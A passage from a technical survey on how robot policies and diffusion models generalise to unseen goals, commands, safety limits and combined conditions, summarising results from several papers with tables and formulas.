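A policy trained on nearby goals might also reach distant ones. Myers and Ji (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, link this ability to planning invariance, meaning that the policy chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. Suppose such a policy can reach any goal up to 10 steps away. Given a goal 20 steps away, it acts as if it were heading for the halfway point, and from there the goal is only 10 steps away. The same argument extends its reach to 40 steps, and so on. Myers and Ji prove that such policies can exist under some assumptions, but ordinary training does not guarantee one.

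In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), cloned policies became worse at reaching nearby goals as the relabelled goals they were trained on grew more distant. Distance alone did not explain the decline, since policies could still perform well when their training included distant goals but favoured near ones. Adding unrelated states as goals harmed every algorithm tested.

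The likely cause is that a distant goal provides little information about the next action. If the robot reaches the office about equally often after turning left as after turning right, training does little to make the network use the goal.

### An early test of unseen goals

Yang and colleagues began with a point that moves around a plane. Most of the recorded paths and goals lay in the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10, and the test goals lay all around that circle and around another with a radius of 20. The right policy is simply to move towards the goal, by at most one unit in each dimension.

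Plain cloning learned this rule from clean expert recordings but overfitted the noise in worse ones. CQL+HER, a pessimistic temporal-difference method, stayed in the upper half after training on clean expert data. It generalised fairly well only when the recordings were plentiful and varied. WGCSL, a form of weighted imitation, did well on every dataset. It multiplies the cloning loss for each recorded action by

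exp(β × A),

where A is the action's estimated advantage and β sets how strongly advantage counts. It also discards actions whose advantage is below a threshold.

Pessimistic methods lower the value estimates for unrecorded actions because those estimates are often too high, and a policy that relies on them behaves badly. But an unseen goal may require an action that is rare in the recordings, such as moving down from the centre of the circle, and these methods then penalize the right action. Weighted imitation fits the recorded actions without penalizing others, so the network can still extend the pattern beyond the recordings.

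Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark of nine datasets and 26 tasks for simulated robot arms and hands. Nine of the tasks resemble the recordings, and the other 17 do not. In one group, every recorded push starts and ends on the right side of a table, and the test tasks move the object's starting position, the goal or both to the left. Four of the 17 new tasks change only the starting position, so the other 13 have unseen goals.

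| Method | Approach | Success on the 9 familiar tasks | Success on the 17 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| CQL+HER | Pessimistic values | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| MSG+HER | Pessimistic values | 68.5% | 43.1% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| Plain cloning | Imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% |

These averages are weaker evidence against pessimism than the results for the point on the plane. On the new tasks, CQL+HER lost 22 percentage points and WGCSL lost 26, and CQL+HER beat GoFAR. Part of CQL+HER's deficit comes from sliding tasks, which it mostly failed with familiar goals too. Lifting an object gives a cleaner comparison. At familiar low heights, CQL+HER succeeded 100% of the time and WGCSL 98.6%, but at greater, unseen heights the rates fell to 44.6% and 66.6%. Yang and colleagues describe pessimism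 only as a possible explanation for the benchmark results.

The GOAT method uses advantage weighting and also gives more weight to state-goal pairs on which several value networks disagree, because disagreement tends to indicate rare examples. Weighting by disagreement raised success on the new tasks by 4.5 points, while advantage weighting raised it from 28.8% to 53.1%.

They motivate these choices with a theorem that limits the policy's shortfall to

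2R / (1 − γ)² × (imitation loss + expert gap + distribution shift + sampling error).

R is the largest reward per step, and γ is now the discount on future rewards. The expert gap is the difference between the behaviour the policy imitates and true expert behaviour. If the test and training goals do not overlap at all, the distribution shift equals its maximum of 2. The limit is then larger than any possible shortfall, so the theorem guarantees nothing for fully unseen goals, although it may still be useful for design.

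### What built-in symmetry adds

On a flat table, pushing a block north is much the same task as pushing it east. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the network:

π(rotated state, rotated goal) = rotated π(state, goal).

If the robot has learned to push a block 10 cm north, the same network weights make it push the block 10 cm east when the whole scene turns by 90 degrees. This holds for eight evenly spaced rotations.

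One experiment, using simulated pushing and pick-and-place tasks, trained agents on goals from one quadrant of the workspace and tested them on goals from all four. The agent with built-in symmetry did better than an ordinary one, and its results varied less between training runs. Both did worse than agents trained on goals from the whole workspace. Four of the eight rotations in the agent's built-in symmetry are enough to map the training quadrant onto the whole workspace, so the restriction should have had little effect on that agent if the symmetry were perfect. The symmetry may be only approximate, for example because the arm's base does not turn with the scene. Both agents also learned by trial and error from the states they reached, so they may have had some experience of the other quadrants.

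A built-in symmetry helps only if the designer chooses the right one. Jung and colleagues tested EquiDP, a robot policy with a built-in symmetry, on unseen goals. In a ball-moving task, changing the assumed symmetry lowered its success rate from 26% to 6%. In a pushing task, replacing an angled camera with one directly overhead raised the success rate from 59% to 80%. Success on familiar goals was not a reliable guide to which choice worked better on unseen ones.

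### Bilinear transduction, step by step

Bilinear transduction, the rewriting method of Netanyahu and colleagues, learns from the recordings how the action should change with the goal. In the earlier example, the training goals ran from 0 to 10 cm and the new goal was at 14 cm. The familiar position of 8 cm is called the anchor.

1. During training, the method pairs up recorded examples. For goals at 3 and 9 cm, it supplies the anchor 3 and the difference 6, and the model has to predict the action recorded for 9.
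2. One network turns the difference Δ into a list of numbers f(Δ), and another turns the anchor x′ into an equally long list g(x′). The prediction is f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + … , the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. At run time, the method looks for an anchor whose difference from the new goal is close to one seen in training. For a goal at 14 cm, an anchor at 8 works. An anchor at 3 would need a difference of 11, which no two goals between 0 and 10 have.
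4. The two networks process the chosen anchor and difference, and the sum of products gives the action. In a robot task, the method picks a whole recorded trajectory by its goal and uses its successive states as anchors.

The method's guarantee rests on two main assumptions. The low-rank assumption is that the right answer really is a sum of a few such products. A sine wave satisfies it, because

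sin(x′ + Δ) = sin(x′) × cos(Δ) + cos(x′) × sin(Δ).

In tests, the method extrapolated repeating patterns accurately but was much less effective on polynomials, even though they can also satisfy the assumption. For example, (x′ + Δ)² equals x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ², a sum of three products. So a suitable formula can exist even if training does not find it accurately enough to extrapolate.

The coverage assumption concerns which pairs training includes. With the goal at 14 cm, it looks like this:

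| | Difference of 1 cm | Difference of 6 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor at 2 cm | Goal at 3 cm, seen | Goal at 8 cm, seen |
| Anchor at 8 cm | Goal at 9 cm, seen | Goal at 14 cm, new |

Training has to cover the other three cells. A rule with several products needs more anchors and differences, varied enough to distinguish the products.

These requirements limit how far the method can extrapolate. Training goals between 0 and 10 cm differ by at most 10 cm, so the method can't reach goals above 20 cm or below −10 cm from any anchor. Netanyahu and colleagues saw this limit in their tests, where predictions stayed accurate for about one width of the training range beyond either end.

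If the assumptions hold and the training error is small enough, they prove that

test error ≤ training error × κ² × (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

M is the largest possible output, κ is larger when training rarely covers the required pairs, and σ is smaller when the products are hard to tell apart. With κ = 2, M = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the test error could be about 1,000 times the training error. The theorem shows that extrapolation is possible, but it guarantees accuracy only when the training error is very small.

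In robot tests of bilinear transduction, the training goals were on one side of a table and the test goals were in an equally wide region on the other. When pushing an object, bilinear transduction missed the goal by 2 cm on average, while an ordinary network missed by 26 cm. A plain linear model did as well as bilinear transduction at moving a hand to a point. When a simulated hand had to carry a ball, bilinear transduction missed by 15 cm, less than half the ordinary network's error but about four times the expert's.

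### Bilinear Flow Policy

In earlier robot tests of bilinear transduction, the model received exact positions and predicted a single action. Jung and colleagues' Bilinear Flow Policy uses camera images instead and generates actions with a flow model. A pretrained vision network turns the images into numbers, and the system combines these with the robot's sensor readings and the goal's coordinates. It subtracts the anchor's numbers from the current ones to get the difference. Each component of the flow's velocity is a sum of products, as in step 2, so different starting noise can still lead to different actions.

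The system also trains a scoring network to choose anchors. During training, the candidates are recorded moments from the same phase of the task, such as reaching or lifting, and the network learns to favour those that give accurate predictions on held-out data. At run time, the system first selects the demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal by the amount most similar to the differences seen in training. The scoring network then chooses a moment within that demonstration.

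Jung and colleagues tested five simulated tasks in seven settings. For each method, they did three training runs with 200 test episodes in each setting, for a total of 4,200 rollouts. Half of these rollouts had unseen goals.

| Method | Familiar goals, images | Unseen goals, images | Unseen goals, exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flow policy | 91% | 30% | 43% |
| EquiDP | 96% | 42% | 78% |
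| Bilinear transduction | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 79% | 96% |

The new policy succeeded on unseen goals 2.63 times as often as the standard policy, although the two did almost equally well on familiar goals. A more powerful network did not close the gap. In one comparison, switching to a transformer lowered the standard policy's success rate on unseen goals from 30% to 20% and raised the new policy's from 59% to 69%.

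Unseen goals were harder to reach when the object's starting position also varied. When moving a ball, the new policy succeeded 99% of the time from a fixed position but only 54% of the time from varied ones.

In the first of two tasks on a real robot arm, the arm had to put a mug on a plate in a part of the table that the demonstrations had not used. In the second, it had to insert a pipette into a tube in a rack of 32 holes, after demonstrations for only ten of them. On unseen goals, the new policy succeeded in 51% of mug trials and 50% of pipette trials, compared with 18% of each for the standard policy. Bilinear transduction, an older method, succeeded in 45% and 34%, so most of the gain on the mug task came from that method. Each method had only one training run. Failures on the mug task became more common as the plate moved further from its training positions.

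The standard policy often failed before the goal should have mattered, unable to grasp the mug or pipette even though they were in their usual places. Its network processes the goal together with the images from the start, so an unfamiliar goal can disturb parts of a task that do not depend on it. With bilinear transduction, the robot tended to freeze instead. The method matched anchors by elapsed time, so once the robot fell behind schedule, its differences from the anchors became unfamiliar.

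### Checking a goal before the robot moves

Jung and colleagues also turn their two main assumptions into checks that need no trial runs on unseen goals. The first check helps to choose among trained policies, because a low error on held-out familiar examples suggests that the sum-of-products form fits the task. They ranked 180 trained policies, each against others for the same task. The 20% of policies with the highest held-out error ranked about 48 percentile points worse on unseen goals than the 20% with the lowest. For standard flow policies, held-out error did not consistently predict performance on unseen goals.

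A second check, residual coverage, is made for each particular goal. The system stores 20,000 differences between training examples and their anchors. For a new goal, it selects an anchor, computes the difference between the two, and scores how deep that difference lies within the stored ones. A goal at 14 cm with an anchor at 8 cm would score well if many training pairs differed by about 6 cm. Across 42 trained policies, cases in the lowest fifth for coverage typically had larger prediction errors than cases in the highest fifth.

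Jung and colleagues measured those errors by comparing each policy's predictions with an expert's actions along the expert's own path, so the policy never had to recover from its own mistakes, as a working robot must. The score only ranks goals by how reliable the policy is likely to be, and has no threshold above which a goal is safe to attempt. It also does not measure feasibility, since a familiar difference can still point to a place the arm cannot reach.

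## Robot commands and safety limits outside the trained range

A robot's speed, or the force it applies, has the same units as the command. Researchers can therefore measure the error for an out-of-range command in metres per second or newtons and compare it with the error inside the trained range.

### Slightly above the trained speed

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation, on forward speeds from −1 to 1 m/s. They then ran it on the real robot. At constant commands of up to 1 m/s, the robot's average speed was off by 2.2%. At a command of 1.23 m/s, 23% above the training limit, it reliably reached 1.2 m/s, an only slightly larger error of about 2.4%.

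This was an easy test because the sideways and turning commands were zero, and ANYmal had probably exceeded 1 m/s at moments during training, since a legged robot's speed oscillates within each stride. The result fits a straight-line continuation, but the command was too close to the edge of the trained range to rule out the alternatives. For example, the flattening network from the earlier walking example would have reached 1.18 m/s at the same command.

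An error outside the trained range is also hard to interpret without knowing the error inside it. In *CANTABILE* (Kim, Choi and Im, 2026), simulated hands learned to play the piano at 0.5 to 1.5 times the written loudness. Even within that range, the loudness they achieved rose by only 0.54 for each unit increase in the command. The researchers did not test louder commands, but a shortfall there would be expected and would be weak evidence about extrapolation.

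Hardware can also keep a robot from following a command. When Margolis and colleagues commanded the Mini Cheetah to run at 6 m/s, it reached 5.46 m/s in simulation and 3.81 m/s in reality, so three-quarters of the real shortfall appeared only on the physical robot. The simulator may have overestimated the strength of the robot's motors or the grip of the floor. A controller without a module for inferring such properties from recent sensor readings reached 5.07 m/s in simulation and 2.49 m/s in reality.

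### Footholds instead of velocities

Moving in a direction that never occurred in training is harder for a policy than moving slightly faster than it did in training. Ciebielski, Burgio and Khadiv (2024), in *Contact-conditioned learning of multi-gait locomotion policies*, compared several ways of commanding simulated legged robots. All the policies cloned an expert controller that plans its movements by optimisation. One policy received a velocity, a type of gait and the phase of the stride. Another received a contact goal specifying which feet should touch the ground after the next change of contact, where they should be relative to the body, and when the change should happen.

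The two-legged robot's training data contained only forward and backward commands, from −1.0 to 1.2 m/s. The researchers told it to walk at 0.5 m/s in directions spaced 10 degrees apart around a full circle. The velocity-conditioned policy could not follow the sideways part of the command. The contact-conditioned policy followed it most closely.

The commanded sideways velocity was zero in every training example, so training did not determine how the network would respond to any other value. Footholds were probably more varied, because the training runs started from randomly disturbed postures and a robot recovering its balance has to step in many different places, some of them to the side. A sideways walk may therefore consist of fairly familiar foot placements. A planner outside the network also sets the contact goals by working out where the feet should go, so part of the extrapolation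 no longer depends on the network.

A second experiment used a four-legged robot, with training velocities from −0.1 to 0.5 m/s forward and up to 0.3 m/s sideways. The tests extended to 1.2 m/s forward and 0.6 m/s sideways. All the policies performed about equally well inside the trained range, but outside it the contact-conditioned policy stayed upright over a larger range of velocities than the velocity-conditioned one.

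The policy that received both the velocity and the contact goal performed worst outside the trained range. Ciebielski and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to the redundant information. If the network has learned to use the velocity, an unfamiliar velocity will disturb its output even when the contact goal alone would have been enough. This policy was among the best at switching between gaits at familiar velocities, so tests inside the range would not have revealed the problem.

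### Growing speed and turn rate together

Margolis and colleagues used two rules to extend the range of velocity commands in the Mini Cheetah's training, either one dimension at a time or jointly. Both rules divide the commands into cells of 0.5 m/s by 0.5 rad/s and extend the range when the robot's tracking reward passes a threshold.

The box curriculum treats speed and turn rate separately, so it combines each new speed with every turn rate already in the range. A robot that has just learned to run straight at 4 m/s may next have to run at 4.5 m/s while turning as fast as it has ever turned on the spot.

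Friction on the floor from the earlier example allows a sideways acceleration of up to 7.8 m/s². On that floor, about a quarter of the commands in a box that extends to 4 m/s and 5 rad/s are physically impossible. In a box that extends to 6 m/s and 6 rad/s, almost half are impossible.

The joint grid curriculum adds a cell's four neighbours only after the robot has tracked both speed and turn rate well in that cell. This lets training reach high speeds and high turn rates without the robot first mastering both at once. The resulting controller followed a larger area of commands than the box curriculum's controller at every error tolerance.

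The area has a curved edge, so separate limits on speed and turn rate do not describe it. The real robot sustained 3.9 m/s in a straight line and spun at 5.7 rad/s on the spot. Doing both at once would take a sideways acceleration of 22 m/s², more than twice the acceleration of gravity. A remote control that caps speed and turn rate separately would still let its user request that combination.

### Force limits on both sides of the range

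A speed command asks for one value, whereas a limit permits everything below it. *FORGE* (2024) trains robots for assembly tasks with a maximum force F_max as the condition and subtracts

β × max(0, F − F_max)

from the reward, where F is the contact force and β sets the size of the penalty. A force of 12 N costs 2β under a limit of 10 N and nothing under a limit of 15 N.

*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) tests force limits above and below the trained range. In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. Each training task had a limit between 6.5 and 9.0 N on the force along the hole. The policy makes small corrections to the peg's position and chooses how fast the peg advances. It also chooses the controller gain, which affects how stiffly the arm resists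 being pushed off course. Friction varies between tasks, and the policy can only infer it from the contact.

Each task also has an allowed range for the gain, and the controller clips every request to that range. The policy receives the force limit as an input, and training penalises forces near or above it, but the controller does not enforce the limit.

An attempt counts as compliant only if the peg goes all the way in and the force never exceeds the limit. Across a mix of trained conditions, 85.8% of the conditioned policy's attempts were compliant, compared with 50.1% for a fixed-gain controller. But a policy that never received the force limit reached 82.4%, which was not significantly different from the conditioned policy's result. A policy can score well under many limits by always applying little force.

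To see whether the policy used the force limit, He and Deng varied the limit while holding friction and the gain range fixed. The policy's speed request runs from −1 (half the normal rate of advance) to 1 (one and a half times the normal rate). The request rose by 0.28 for each newton added to the limit when the limit was an input, and by about 0.0001 when it was not. They then tested the policy outside the trained range without retraining it.

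| Force limit | Position | Compliant attempts | Did the peg go all the way in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 N | Below the range | 0% | In most attempts |
| 6.5 N | Tightest trained limit | 36.9% | Yes |
| 9.25 to 10 N | Above the range | Over 98% | In every attempt |

The policy adjusted in the right direction on both sides of the trained range. With limits above 9 N it advanced faster, and with limits below 6.5 N it advanced more slowly and pressed with less force. With a limit of 5.5 N, it still exceeded it in every attempt that reached full depth.

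Complying with a force limit above the trained range does not by itself show that the learned response continued, because a looser limit is easier to satisfy. A policy that behaved the same at 10 N as at 9 N would also have complied. Only the faster advance shows that the response continued. A tighter limit requires the policy to change its behaviour, and it may still exceed the limit if it changes in the right direction but by too little.

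The failure at 5.5 N may not be due to extrapolation, however. Compliance was already low at 6.5 N, although 40% of the training tasks had limits between 6.5 and 7.0 N. He and Deng attribute the failure to the mechanics of the task and the controller. One phase of the insertion follows a fixed probing motion that the policy cannot slow down, which may keep the force above some minimum. They did not test this directly by training a policy on limits near 5.5 N.

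The policy can also get a higher reward by briefly exceeding the force limit than by leaving an insertion unfinished, because finishing adds 5 points and failing subtracts 1. Under a limit of 6.5 N, the two penalties for high force in their formula together subtract 2.0 points per step at 6.5 N and 2.5 points at 6.6 N, and the total penalty rises smoothly through the limit.

### Learned and enforced responses to force

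A policy's response to force can level off at the edge of its training data. In *How Force Enters Matters* (2026), force is a sensor reading rather than a user's command, and the robot has to stop when the force rises. Two policies imitated the same demonstrations about equally well. The one with a simple force input responded at least as strongly as the other to the forces in the demonstrations, but its response stopped growing at higher forces. The real robot running this policy exceeded a 15 N safety limit on every attempt.

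The second policy used FiLM, a method in which one input scales and shifts the network's internal signals. Its response kept growing as forces rose above those in the demonstrations, until the robot stopped and backed away. The real robot stopped by itself in every attempt, at a median force of 2.5 N. This difference had not shown up in the imitation error.

Engineers can also build the limit into the controller. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), the controller reduces the commands it allows once the robot touches something. When the researchers commanded 20 N against a rigid stop, the force settled within 1 N of the 5 N limit in 0.3 seconds on average. This protection does not depend on a network's trained range, but the settled force could still be up to 1 N over the limit.

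### Cost limits that training never used

Other safety limits apply to a whole episode. Designers assign points to unsafe events, such as 1 for every step a robot spends outside a boundary, and limit the total. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected experience at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested their policies at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70.

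Their method, CCPO, learns to estimate the future reward and the future cost of an action under any limit. Each estimate is a sum of products, with one factor for the situation and action and one for the limit, much as in bilinear transduction. For a limit c, the method then calculates a target policy proportional to

π(a | s, c) × exp((Q_reward − λ × Q_cost) / η).

Q_reward and Q_cost are the two estimates, λ is the amount subtracted from reward per unit of cost, and a smaller η gives the estimates more influence. Stricter limits lead to a larger λ. Suppose a fast action has an estimated reward of 10 and cost of 5, and a slow one has a reward of 6 and cost of 1. When λ is 0.5, the fast action scores 7.5 and the slow one 5.5, but when λ is 2, they score 0 and 4.

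The policy network learns to imitate these target policies, so it can train on safety limits at which no robot has collected experience. For those limits, it depends on the estimates being accurate.

Yao and colleagues compared CCPO with two simpler approaches. One appends the limit to the state, and the other trains a separate policy for each limit and blends the two nearest ones. For a limit of 10, the second approach takes 1.5 times the action for 20 minus 0.5 times the action for 40, which is the same extrapolation as guidance with a weight of 1.5.

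The table shows how far the total cost exceeded the limit, averaged over the ten limits at which no robot had collected experience. The two blends use different training algorithms (PPO and TRPO).

| Task | CCPO | Limit appended to the state | Blend (PPO) | Blend (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 11.07 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 0.21 | 7.23 |
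| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 11.18 | 60.39 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 6.73 | 0.03 |

A policy can have a low excess and still perform poorly. The PPO blend kept the circling drone safest, but it earned only 55% of CCPO's reward on that task.

The averages also combine six in-between limits with four that are out of range (10, 15, 65 and 70). CCPO's average excess of 3.25 for the ant could come from small violations at every limit, or from an excess of more than 30 at the limit of 10 and none elsewhere. For the running drone, the average of 0.33 means that the average excess at any single limit is at most 3.3. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess that shrinks as training covers more limits, but the bound holds only inside a chosen interval that the training limits divide evenly.

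### Safety budgets learned from recordings

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives Decision Transformer a cost budget, which the software counts down as it does the target return.

Giving the network the cost limit as an input was not enough to keep the robots safe. With a limit of 10, the cost averaged 4.4 times the limit over five tasks and was 11.8 times the limit on the worst one. The network learns to predict what players did when the remaining cost was 10, not to treat 10 as a maximum.

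The two requests can also conflict. Suppose a user asks for a return of 100 with a cost limit of 10, but the best recording within that limit earned 80 at a cost of 8. The policy may then exceed the limit to earn more than 80, or stay within it and earn less than 100. During training, Liu and colleagues copy the safe recording and raise its labels to a return of 100 and a cost of 10, so that the network learns to respond to the impossible request with the best safe behaviour. Conservative regularisation, the repair by Nguyen and colleagues for high target returns, raises labels in a similar way but doesn't involve a cost limit.

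The full method also outputs a range of possible actions instead of a single one. Its cost averaged 0.72 times the limit and stayed below the limit on all five tasks. Without the relabelled recordings, the average was 1.54 times the limit, and the cost kept rising as the researchers raised the target return. These are averages, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues also tried budgets above the highest cost in the recordings. Their method's actual cost levelled off. When plain cloning took the budget as an input, its cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on the others. As with force limits above 9 N, levelling off is enough to stay safe when the budget is above the trained range.

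A total cost cannot fall below zero, so recordings that include runs without violations cover the strictest budget a user can set. But the countdown can still leave the trained range. If a robot with a budget of 10 incurs a cost of 12, its remaining budget is −2, which no recording can contain. Unless the software stops the count at zero, the policy receives an out-of-range condition just after the robot exceeds its limit. *CORMA* (2026), which extends the approach to several limits at once, describes the same countdown.

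Two other successors use the limit more directly. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost penalty during training and adjusts its size automatically. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the future cost of actions at run time and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those within the limit.

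Such a check needs accurate cost estimates, which are hard to learn from recordings. Liu and colleagues point out that a constant error matters more for cost than for reward. Adding 10 points to every reward estimate doesn't change which action looks best, but underestimating every cost by 3 lets an action with a true cost of 12 pass a limit of 10.

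## In-between values and new combinations of familiar conditions

Most of the evidence on in-between conditions and corners comes from image generators, because researchers can choose exactly which pictures a model trains on.

### Filling a wide gap

Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, trained a diffusion model on faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling, then tried to generate faint smiles with it. To remove faint smiles from the training photographs, they kept only those on which an ensemble of five classifiers confidently agreed with the label, and then only the most extreme of those, which left 60,000 images.

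The model had no input for the strength of a smile. The researchers steered it with a classifier that estimates, from a half-finished image x, how likely the face is to be smiling. Such guidance normally pushes an image towards one class. They pushed towards both classes at once by adding this to the model's score:

30 × ∇ log P(smiling | x) + 30 × ∇ log P(not smiling | x).

The product of the two probabilities is largest when each is 0.5, so the combined push favours faces that the classifier cannot decide about.

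A separate classifier then rated 10,000 generated faces, and the researchers compared its ratings with an even spread from "not smiling" to "smiling". The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 3.5 for ordinary samples from the model and 0.61 for guided ones. Raising the factor from 30 to 75 lowered the divergence to 0.19 but produced more images with visible defects. The method also generated intermediate ages and hair colours.

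Some faint smiles might have slipped through the filter, and the model might have copied them. Comparing generated faces with the most similar training images revealed no copying, although a model trained on only 5,000 images seemed to memorise some extreme images. A synthetic test is more convincing because it needs no filter. Each training image showed a white circle centred in the left or right fifth of the picture. With guidance towards both sides, 78% of generated images on average had a circle in the middle, where the training data had none, and about 4% had either no circle or two circles.

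These experiments show that a diffusion model can generate values across a wide gap in its training data, but not that it can produce a specific value within that gap. Deschenaux and colleagues could not reliably sample a narrow range, such as one precise skin tone. The midpoint can also be ambiguous, since a face halfway between blond and black hair might have brown hair or hair that is half blond and half black. For some attributes, such as the rotation of a 3D object, the models had trouble generating in-between values at all.

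The paper does not claim true extrapolation. Generating a smile broader than any in the data would require a model that can draw such a face and a signal that steers towards it. A classifier trained to separate two groups may not provide that signal, because it may learn only the simplest difference between them. A preliminary experiment did produce faces with green lips from a model whose training data contained none, using a classifier trained on synthetic data. The paper leaves extrapolation far from the training data to future work.

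### Entering an in-between number

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes, with the number itself as a condition, and measured the results directly from the pixels. Accuracy on the trained values was 100% for all four skills.

| Skill | Trained values | Accuracy in between | Accuracy out of range |
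|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a circle | Radii of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle | A square 36 pixels wide | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation of an arrow | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | No values to test | 52.5% |

The trained radii were only one pixel apart, so a request for 12.5 was half a pixel from a trained value. The high in-between scores are therefore weak evidence about gaps as wide as the one between a broad smile and no smile.

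Outside the range, the models continued the trend for a short distance. Every training run succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed at 27 and above. Training on 80,000 images instead of 10,000 made no clear difference, but changing how the condition was encoded did. Models that passed the radius through a simple linear layer scored 51.5% outside the range, while those using either of two encodings that transformers commonly use for word positions scored less than 10%.

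For rotation, too, whether untrained values count as in-between depends on the coordinates. The untrained angles lie between 315° and 45°, so on a circle they fill a gap between trained values. But the network receives the sine and cosine of the angle, and every untrained angle has a cosine above the training maximum of 0.71. Results were correspondingly mixed across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. All ten fitted the trained angles perfectly, but on the untrained angles four had an average error below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 30° and failed badly near 0°.

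### Combining conditions by formula

A biologist may have pictures of untreated cells, of cells given drug A and of cells given drug B, and want to predict the effect of giving both. Write p₀ for the baseline distribution and p_A and p_B for the distributions under each condition. A common approach treats each condition as a multiplier on the baseline:

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × [p_A(x) / p₀(x)] × [p_B(x) / p₀(x)] = p_A(x) × p_B(x) / p₀(x).

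Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the scores add:

S(x) = S_A(x) + S_B(x) − S₀(x).

Classifier-free guidance is a similar weighted sum with only one condition.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that composing diffusion models works under a requirement they call factorised conditionals. The coordinates of the output, such as pixels, must split into separate blocks that vary independently under the baseline, and each condition must change only its own block relative to the baseline.

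Suppose the baseline is an empty living room, condition A adds a couch and condition B adds a painting. The couch changes pixels near the floor, and the painting changes pixels on the wall. On the wall, p_A equals p₀, so the two cancel and leave p_B, the distribution with a painting. Near the floor, p_B and p₀ cancel in the same way, which leaves p_A, the distribution with a couch. If the scores are exact, an ordinary diffusion sampler generates rooms with both objects, even though neither source distribution contains such a room.

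How well combining distributions works depends heavily on the baseline. Bradley and colleagues combined distributions of images that each showed one object at a fixed place. With an empty scene as the baseline, the method placed several objects correctly, though its results got worse as the number rose towards nine. With the usual baseline, an unconditional model of all the one-object images, it often produced no objects at all. In that baseline, an object in one place means that every other place is empty, so the contents of different places are not independent.

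Many conditions don't affect separate sets of pixels. A painting's style and subject, for example, both affect the whole picture. The theory still applies if style and subject are separate in some hidden set of features, even if those features are unknown. But the guarantee then covers only the formula, and an ordinary sampler may not produce the distribution that the formula describes. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", but combining it with "photo of a horse" gave strange results, because the dog and horse prompts both control the subject.

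### An example with two numbers

Suppose each output is a pair of numbers, each with a bell-shaped distribution and mean zero. Under condition A their variances are 1 and 10, under condition B they are 10 and 1, and under the baseline both are 1.1. The weights on the three distributions are 1, 1 and −1.

Multiplying bell curves adds the reciprocals of their variances, each times its weight. For either number,

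1/1 + 1/10 − 1/1.1 = 0.191,

so the correct combination has a variance of 1/0.191 = 5.24. Soiffer and colleagues proved that a deterministic sampler using the summed scores multiplies and divides the variances instead:

1 × 10 / 1.1 = 9.09.

The sampler starts from noise with a variance of 1 and gradually stretches it. Each score adds its own rate of growth, multiplied by the score's weight, to the logarithm of the variance. The total growth is ln 1 + ln 10 − ln 1.1 = ln 9.09. The same rule gives the variance of 0.06 in the earlier guidance example, which is 1³ / 4².

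Changing only the baseline gives the four cases that they tested.

| Baseline variance | Correct variance | Deterministic sampler | Factorised? | Do the sources cover the result well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 1.1 | 5.24 | 9.09 | No | No |

When the baseline is 1, condition A changes only the second number and condition B changes only the first. The conditions are therefore factorised, and the sampler is correct. Raising the baseline from 1 to 1.1 nearly halves the correct variance. If the baseline is about 0.91 or lower, the sum of the reciprocals is zero or negative, so no valid combination exists.

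The last column concerns the network. Under condition A, the first number falls outside ±3 only about 0.3% of the time, but in the correct combination, which has variance 5.24, it does so about 19% of the time. The sampler therefore has to rely on scores in regions where the network had few training examples.

### When correction makes things worse

Soiffer and colleagues split the total error into two parts. Inference-time approximation error arises because the sampler does not produce the distribution the formula defines, even with exact scores. The gap between 5.24 and 9.09 is an error of this kind. Score estimation error arises because the network's scores are inexact.

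*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) introduced a method that reduces the sampler's part of the error. It runs K half-finished samples, called particles, side by side. At each step it calculates how far the summed scores lead each particle away from the intended path. For the two-condition formula, a particle's weight changes at a rate that depends on

g = (σ²/2) × (|S_A|² + |S_B|² − |S₀|² − |S_A + S_B − S₀|²),

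where σ sets how much noise the sampler adds. The method then resamples, which means that it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. With one particle there is nothing to choose between, so K = 1 is the uncorrected sampler.

The table shows the sliced Wasserstein distance between the generated samples and the correct distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. The learned scores come from a network trained on 10,000 samples, and each distance is an average over 30 runs.

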